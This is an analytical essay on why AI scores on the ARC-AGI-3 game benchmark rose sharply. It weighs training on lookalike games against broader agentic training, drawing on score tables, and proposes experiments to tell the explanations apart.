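*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could raise scores on the older tests without seeing the private puzzles. A model generates new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them. A program checks the answers, which is easy because a grid is either right or wrong. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process with the improved model. This can scale to millions of puzzles.

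The effect depends on how densely the practice covers the possible puzzles. Suppose, for illustration, that every puzzle applies two of 200 operations in sequence, such as reflecting a shape and then recolouring it. There are 40,000 such sequences, so a million random practice puzzles would cover each about 25 times. The model would have practised the solution to every private puzzle, even though the puzzles themselves were new. With three operations there are eight million sequences, and a million puzzles could cover at most an eighth of them. The model would then have to combine operations in ways it hadn't practised, which takes some generalisation.

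Two small systems show how much specialised preparation can raise scores. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter model. The team relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and on further training during the test. Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model, scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 without a special harness. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and was trained only on the puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. It scored only 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

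A high score on the older tests is therefore weak evidence of general ability unless one knows how developers prepared the model. Frontier models may have got their scores differently, and Chollet and colleagues themselves think that reasoning models can adapt to tasks some distance from their training.

### Could the same thing explain the rise on ARC-AGI-3?

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months, even with the minimal harness. A specific cause, such as a new kind of training data, would explain that speed well. Companies also had a strong incentive to train for the test. François Chollet appeared on stage with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the launch event in March (ARC Prize, 2026). OpenAI later featured the result in the second paragraph of its Astra announcement.

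Training for the test would also have been easy. The 25 public games show the format, and the software automatically detects when a player has won. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the studio built its engine to run at 1,000 frames per second, so the game would hardly slow down training. People told Barber and Denain that a model needs to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts at a task to learn from it. The ARC-AGI-3 format also meets this condition, because every game starts with an easy tutorial.

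Lookalike games for training would have cost developers a modest amount. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, and $20,000 for rare, complex ones. Even at $20,000 each, a thousand games would cost $20 million, or 2% of the budget Anthropic had reportedly discussed. A model that writes good code could make them for much less.

The main argument against this explanation is that the private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. ARC Prize claims that ARC-AGI-3 "can't be memorized" because these games are hidden, but developers could still have trained models on similar games. How much this training would help depends on how varied those games were, and ARC Prize has not published an experiment on this.

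Direct training on the public games is less plausible, at least for Claude Opus 5. When that model set its record of 30.2% in July, The Decoder reported that models had solved only six of the 25 public games. If Anthropic had trained Opus 5 extensively on those games, the model should have solved most of them.

Progress on other games is also evidence that the gains on ARC-AGI-3 didn't come only from training for that test. Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots in June, before the large jumps on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so by the end of July. Astra passed 75% of the 100 new games written for *Gym-Anything-RT* when the games paused while it thought. Those games look quite different from ARC-AGI-3, and nobody could have trained on them in advance. A company might have trained separately for Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3, but that explanation becomes less likely with each additional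 game its models do well on.

Astra scored far higher in a different harness with no change in its training, so some of the ability that looks new in the autumn scores may also have been there earlier, undetected.

Training on the public games seems unlikely to have produced the rise. Practice on lookalike games could have contributed a lot, and nothing on record rules that out. But such practice can't easily explain why the models improved at so many other games over the same months.

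### Good at still puzzles, bad at games

ARC Prize's results page offers another clue. Several smaller or cheaper models do well on ARC-AGI-2 and very badly on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% |
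| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |

Games may require a larger model than static puzzles do. To win a game, a model has to keep a theory consistent over hundreds of moves and revise it when a new level contradicts it, whereas a static puzzle presents all its evidence at once. A small model might solve the puzzle but lose track in the game.

These models may instead have lacked the right training. Developers have been able to collect or generate ARC-style puzzles since 2019, but they could only start imitating the games after the preview in July 2025. On this view, the first four models had been trained on tasks close to those in ARC-AGI-2 but on none close to those in ARC-AGI-3. The missing training could have been on similar games or on long tasks of any kind.

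Size alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's strongest model in July, and it has the same gap as the small models. Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Google's faster and cheaper line, but it scored 35%. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7 of xAI's Grok, released about six weeks apart, the score on the still puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 fell from 67.1% to 61.4%, while the score on the games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from 2.11% to 10.05%. The improvement at games therefore didn't come from a better ability to solve still puzzles.

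The unlisted harness could explain some of this, especially since ARC Prize introduced the Provider Adapter in early September, between the two Grok releases. If Sonnet 5.5 had its reasoning retained and Inkling 2 Small didn't, the 70-point gap between them is weaker evidence about the effects of size or training. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because early levels carry little weight and the squared ratio heavily penalises extra moves. A real difference would probably remain after correcting for both, since Astra's score differed by only about 36 points between harnesses at maximum effort.

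### Training for work that happens to help with games

Developers may have made models better at games without targeting any game. Barber and Denain report growing interest in long tasks in which a model uses several programs before submitting a result. OpenAI mentions "targeted training for professional environments" for Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks.

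Training on copied websites is a lot like playing a game. The model looks at a screen, clicks on something and sees what changed. It has to remember which pages it has already tried, and a grader rewards it only if the final state is right. A model trained on hundreds of these sites would get plenty of practice at exploring an interface and abandoning a plan that isn't working.

OpenAI has also worked on memory. In Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. As far as the published descriptions show, the ARC-AGI-3 tests didn't use this feature, but a model that had learned to keep good notes for long coding jobs would have an advantage in the Standard harness.

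If this account is right, Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol should extend to long tasks outside games. OpenAI's own figures partly bear this out.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work with a command line) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| MRCR (finding items in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens) | 73.8% | 96.3% |
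| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The large gains in science work and professional tasks fit the account well, as does the better recall of long texts. But the combined index hardly moved, so Astra didn't get better at everything. OpenAI also chose which tests to publish, and it could have trained for some of those too.

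A task on a copied website comes with an instruction, such as finding the cheapest flat for certain dates, but players of ARC-AGI-3 games have to work out the goal themselves. Training on office tasks therefore explains exploring and remembering better than it explains how models learned to guess the goal. They could have learned that from debugging, for example, where a programmer often has to infer what code was meant to do, or from practice on games with hidden goals.

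### What would settle it

The simplest solution would be for developers to answer a few narrow questions. Did the model's reinforcement learning include any games, and did any of them hide the rules or the goal? Did anyone design training tasks after seeing ARC-AGI-3? Anthropic's statement about ARC-AGI-2 shows that a company can disclose this kind of information without revealing its methods. ARC Prize could ask for answers before it publishes an official score, though it would have to trust the companies to answer truthfully.

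Readers don't have to trust developers as much when a test is new. OpenAI tested its models on recent software flaws because it worried that they had encountered the older ones in ExploitBench during training. On flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0%, compared with 100% on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, compared with 78.5%. Newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure contamination exactly.

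With games, a tester can control for difficulty better by testing people too. ARC Prize could take some of its private games and change only the surface, with a different grid size, renumbered colours and new names for the actions. A model that depended on practice with the format would do worse, while people's scores would barely change. A harder version would keep the hidden rules and goals but replace the grid with something else, such as a strange control panel. If Astra still learned these games about as efficiently as people, practice on similar games would be a poor explanation of its score.

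An experiment on an open model could test whether small models score poorly because of their size or their training. Researchers could train one copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on thousands of generated lookalike games, and another for equally long on computer tasks with no games. ARC Prize would then run both on the semi-private games in the same harness. If the first copy rose from 6% to 60% and the second did not improve, small models would have been missing the targeted practice. If both rose that much, training on ordinary computer tasks would be enough to raise scores. If neither did, the model was probably too small or the training too short.
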